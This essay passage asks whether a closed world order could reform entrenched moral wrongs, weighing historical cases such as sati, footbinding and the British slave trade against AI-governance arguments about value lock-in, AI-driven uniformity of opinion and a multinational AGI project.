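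Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a better example for the pessimist. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Enforcement seems to have changed people's beliefs as well as their behaviour. But the Mormons lived in American territory, so the pressure came from a larger society they already belonged to. A world government could put the same pressure on a minority, but not if the whole world shared the practice.

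The optimist forgets how much help the reformers got from outside. Vidyasagar was heavily outnumbered and needed a government that could ignore the majority, while the Chinese campaign against footbinding relied on a missionary pledge and foreign ridicule. The optimist also concludes only that a closed order *can* reform, which is a very weak claim. China could have given up footbinding when Che Ruoshui objected to it, but it took another six centuries to do so.

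Both arguments depend on the assumption that if one group deserves the credit, removing the other would have made little difference. That assumption is wrong for joint causes, because removing either one can prevent the result.

### Three closed worlds

The kind of closed order determines which of the five components of a reform would survive. The table compares a world government that allows free debate, one whose people all hold the same opinions, and one whose rulers designed the population to agree with them.

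| Component | Free debate | Uniform opinion | Designed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Survives | Rare, because few people ever hear an objection | Absent, unless the design has a flaw |
| Advocates | Survive, but cannot work from abroad | Few and isolated | None |
| Authority | One government, with no other to appeal to | Able to act, but sees no reason to | AI systems that enforce the founders' values |
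| Pressure | Votes, strikes and boycotts, but no foreign rivals | Very little | None |
| Compliance | Mixed, as in past reforms | Easy once opinion changes | Complete, with whatever the founders wanted |

People in the world with free debate could still use most of the methods of the British campaign against the slave trade, such as publishing, petitioning and refusing to buy sugar. But they could not move to a place with different laws. A summary of the case against world government from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, points out that people harmed by such a government's policies could not "vote with their feet". The widow near Hyderabad, for example, would have gained nothing by crossing the river if the same law had applied on both sides.

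A minority like Vidyasagar's would also have no outside power to overrule the majority. A constitutional court might do it, if its judges did not share the majority's beliefs. Grant and his colleagues found it easy to legislate for Hindu widows because none of them was Hindu. But judges in a world state would have grown up with any custom that was universal.

An example in *Beyond Existential Risk* shows how much could depend on self-correction. Suppose terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A world government would remove this risk, but would permanently make the future 5 per cent less valuable by reducing moral diversity and giving the authorities more control. If a good future is worth 100, refusing the world government is worth 99 on average and accepting it is worth 95, so refusing is better. But if the government might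 soon notice the harm and undo it, accepting becomes better once the chance of this is above 80 per cent. Two people who agree on every other figure could therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about how likely closed orders are to correct themselves.

In the world with uniform opinion, the prospects for reform depend largely on whether people really agree. If they are only hiding their doubts, reform could come very quickly, as it did when footbinding collapsed once enough families could see others stopping. If they truly agree, reform has to wait for someone to think of a new objection. Roy did not have to do this, since he could quote earlier Hindu jurists.

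The third of these worlds is the worst for reformers. MacAskill expects that people in a future dictatorship would sincerely support the regime, because it would have designed them to, and that it would not need surveillance. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine them secretly hating their rulers. Bengali families tried something similar when they brought up girls to look forward to the pyre, but upbringing is unreliable, and the families still needed ropes to keep widows there. A regime that designs its people might be able to leave out the moral feelings that Adam Smith thought custom could not destroy.

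MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine digital minds that never complain about their servitude and enjoy it, though keeping them in it might still be wrong. Elizabeth Anderson's advice to listen to the people whom a practice harms would fail here, because these minds would fully endorse their servitude every time they were asked.

This result does not require a dictator. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people growing up without others controlling their views too much. If parents could choose their children's values, most would probably choose their own and consider it good parenting. Orthodox parents in Bengal in 1820 would surely have given their daughters a firm belief in sati. A free society could therefore end up in the third world through millions of separate, well-meant decisions.

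The founders could also design for change. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That would preserve a route to reform, but only through the channels the founders had thought to approve, and pandits writing such a constitution for India might have approved only scripture.

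### Whether AI makes people think alike

AI might make opinion uniform even in a world with free debate, without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a language model learns from what people write, people learn from the model, and the next version learns from them. Each side treats the other's agreement as new evidence, although part of it only repeats what that side already said. The paper uses "lock-in" more narrowly than Finnveden does, to mean a whole population becoming stuck in a false belief.

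In the mathematical model, an AI adviser and its users all try to estimate the same unknown number. The users take noisy measurements and tell the adviser what they believe, and the adviser sends back a summary of everyone's beliefs, so each user hears an echo of their own. The strength of the echo depends on how much each side trusts the other. Suppose there are 100 users, the adviser gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the adviser's confidence a weight of λ₂. Every trip round the loop then multiplies the echo by 100 × λ₁ × λ₂.

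If both weights are 0.08, the multiplier is 0.64, and after ten trips the echo has faded to about 1 per cent of its original strength. If both are 0.12, the multiplier is 1.44, and the echo is 38 times as strong after the same number of trips. Fresh measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so a growing echo eventually outweighs them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if and only if the multiplier is at most 1.

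This is less serious than it sounds, because a false estimate can still be close to the truth. Above the threshold, the group is stuck with something like an average of its early measurements, which may be quite accurate if many people made them and their errors were unrelated. The main danger is a prejudice shared by most early users, because the loop would make everyone certain of it before later experience could correct it. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, which would limit the multiplier.

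They tested the idea with 100 simulated people, each played by a small language model, who repeatedly consulted an authority that knew the group's opinions. The four topics came from an online debating forum and included falling populations and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. On all four, the group moved towards one extreme. Real people are probably more stubborn than language models told to update their beliefs and, unlike the simulated people, they keep encountering new evidence.

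The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the people's own messages. The variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the simpler GPT-3.5. At each of the three version changes they could test, the trend turned downwards. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They are not certain why the drops happened, and the models are now several generations old.

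Researchers were still arguing about this in 2026. *Argument Collapse* (2026) argues that language models flatten long public debates, and *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares how often 105 models choose the same answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the claim that models answer open-ended questions in much the same way. Three versions of the AI model Claude helped to run *The One-Word Census* and were also among the models it tested. The author discloses this and made the main decisions, so this was not improper. But if researchers come to rely on AI to study whether it narrows opinion, they may share its blind spots.

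People often disagree with what they read, so similar answers from AI need not make them think alike. AI could also widen the range of opinion. Most widows in Bengal could not read Manu and depended on relatives and priests to tell them what he said. A truthful assistant would have told them they were free to live. Variety rose in some of Qiu and colleagues' data, and they suggest that users there may have been learning to do more with the models. On this evidence, it is reasonable to worry that AI will make people think alike, but too early to expect it.

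### Whether reflection would be enough

Perhaps a closed order could do without outsiders because its people would eventually reason their way to better values. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected even a global dictator to do this. The idea is plausible partly because many moral disputes are partly about facts, and AI should be good at settling facts and pointing out bad reasoning. Guive Assadi, a researcher on AI governance, gives two further reasons in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. People might discover moral truths as they discover physics, if such truths exist, and if they don't, people's values might still converge once everyone had thought them through properly.

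MacAskill and Moorhouse are not convinced that moral reflection leads people to the same views. They compare it to a walk. People who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart, and humanity has not walked far yet. People agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose, and this agreement could break down once everyone has plenty of them. Past progress is also weak evidence, since liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to win wars and grow rich, or because trade rewards conformity.

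They also observe that past movements often succeeded because the victims organised and spoke for themselves, which chickens cannot do. This is a fair warning about the wrongs that remain, but not every earlier wrong ended that way. Foot-binding ended even though the girls whose mothers bound their feet had no movement of their own.

The historical cases suggest a different limit, that reflection mainly supplies the idea. Chinese parents who already thought footbinding useless, and Britons who were uneasy about the slave trade, would have learned nothing new from more reflection. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has been a large force in changing values so far. The pandits Roy argued with for years mostly kept their opinions, which supports Hanson's view.

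AI could help with the other components too. A system could have privately asked every Chinese family in a district whether it would stop binding its daughters' feet if thirty others did, and found those thirty in an afternoon. Assadi thinks future technology may also make promises easier to enforce. Reformers in a closed order that used AI this way would no longer need missionaries to supply the method.

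### Independent centres

If it matters little whether help comes from foreigners, the number of independent centres of power and thought may matter instead. A centre is independent if its members can form their own view of a practice, act on that view and survive everyone else's disapproval. A foreign country usually qualifies, but a province or a church can too.

Independence explains several cases better than foreignness does. The Philadelphia Quakers and the rulers of Mysore and Baroda could act ahead of their neighbours because they ran their own affairs. Pigou, a magistrate in Cuttack, had the right view of sati but lacked independence, and his superiors stopped him.

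The princely states' record on sati is the main evidence on the other side. Most of their rulers did little until the Company pressed them, and until then their independence protected the custom. So having many centres is not enough if they all share the same beliefs or the same interest in keeping a practice going.

A calculation in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and rosehadshar, 2026) can illustrate how much this matters. The paper argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, and that several democratic countries should control it together. Suppose each country's leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses, and four leaders would have to conspire to turn the project into an autocracy. If the four risks are independent, the chance that all four leaders have such impulses is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

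But leaders can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose half of each leader's risk comes from something that would affect all four at once, such as a war scare or bad advice from the same AI system. The chance that all four turn authoritarian is then just over 10 per cent, more than sixty times as high as if their risks were independent. The risk also accumulates over time. Even with independent risks, if four new leaders took office every ten years, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that all four would be authoritarian at some point in a thousand years.

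MacAskill and rosehadshar also argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds far more moral diversity than going from there to the whole world. This is probably true of extremes, but counting people is a poor way to measure diversity. The 50,000 or more Hindus who signed petitions against widow remarriage all held the same opinion on that subject. A few hundred Quakers with the freedom to live differently may be more useful to a society that needs correcting. Their suggestion that the project's first constitution should expire after a fixed time, so that its members have to renegotiate it, is more promising.

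More independence also has a drawback. Assadi warns of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they won the fights over territory and their way of life spread. Independent centres that compete hard enough may all have to adopt the same cruel practice because the ones that refuse fall behind. Assadi thinks only a world government, strong cooperation between states or a lasting advantage for defenders could prevent this. If each of these has a 50 per cent chance of being absent, given that the previous ones are absent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent.

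MacAskill's 2022 book therefore recommended limits on competition and a long period of reflection before humanity makes any permanent commitment. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to impose this could itself lock in its values, and that MacAskill does not consider this danger. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under open competition. His objection is strong. The East India Company could stop widow burning because no one in India could resist it, so no one could have stopped it from making a cruel custom compulsory either.

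Hanson is less worried about immortal rulers than MacAskill is. He says that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values still change a great deal, as do the values of individual people during their lives. This is a good reply to the claim that immortality alone would freeze values, but a weaker one to Finnveden and his co-authors, because the institution they describe keeps checking its systems against stored originals, which no city has ever been able to do. Hanson adds that even a lasting world power would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is true on his assumptions, but it would not help the people who suffered under that power before then.

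The best compromise is probably a world of many communities, each able to refuse the others' customs, under a common authority with few powers. The authority would enforce people's right to leave their community and prevent communities from conquering one another. The order as a whole would be closed, but a child bride or a widow in one community could still reach another. Keeping the authority's powers few is the hard part. MacAskill calls the general problem a paradox, because one has to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

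### What a few cases can support

The seven main cases here are the end of sati, three Indian marriage laws, the end of footbinding, the abolition of the British slave trade and the attack on caste. They amount to fewer than seven separate pieces of evidence, because the first four happened in one colony and the campaigners often knew of one another's work.

They are also cases that historians study because something changed. Suppose an optimist thinks a society without outside enforcement has a 60 per cent chance of ending a given wrong within a century, and a pessimist thinks it has a 20 per cent chance. Finding that a randomly chosen society had ended the wrong would favour the optimist by three to one. But looking for a success and finding British abolition barely favours the optimist, because both expected some successes. A fair test would need a list of entrenched wrongs that includes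 those nobody ended. Any such list would miss some of them, because people still do not recognise them as wrongs.

These cases cannot show how likely a closed order would be to correct itself, and anyone who gives a probability is mostly guessing. The cases are more useful for ruling out general claims. British abolition disproves the claim that a society never gives up a profitable wrong unless a stronger power forces it to. Chinese critics objected to footbinding for six centuries, so the presence of free-thinking critics does not guarantee that a wrong will soon be corrected.

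Over very long periods, the exact probability of reform matters less than whether it is above zero. If a closed order had only a 1 per cent chance per century of ending some wrong, it would still have a 63 per cent chance of ending it within ten thousand years, though an appalling number of people would suffer in the meantime. That figure assumes the order stays open to change for that long. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of settling into a permanent state, it will eventually do so. If the chance of permanent lock-in were 3 per cent per century and the chance of reform 1 per cent, reform would come first only about one time in four. In a world whose rulers had designed everyone to agree, the chance of reform might be zero from the start.
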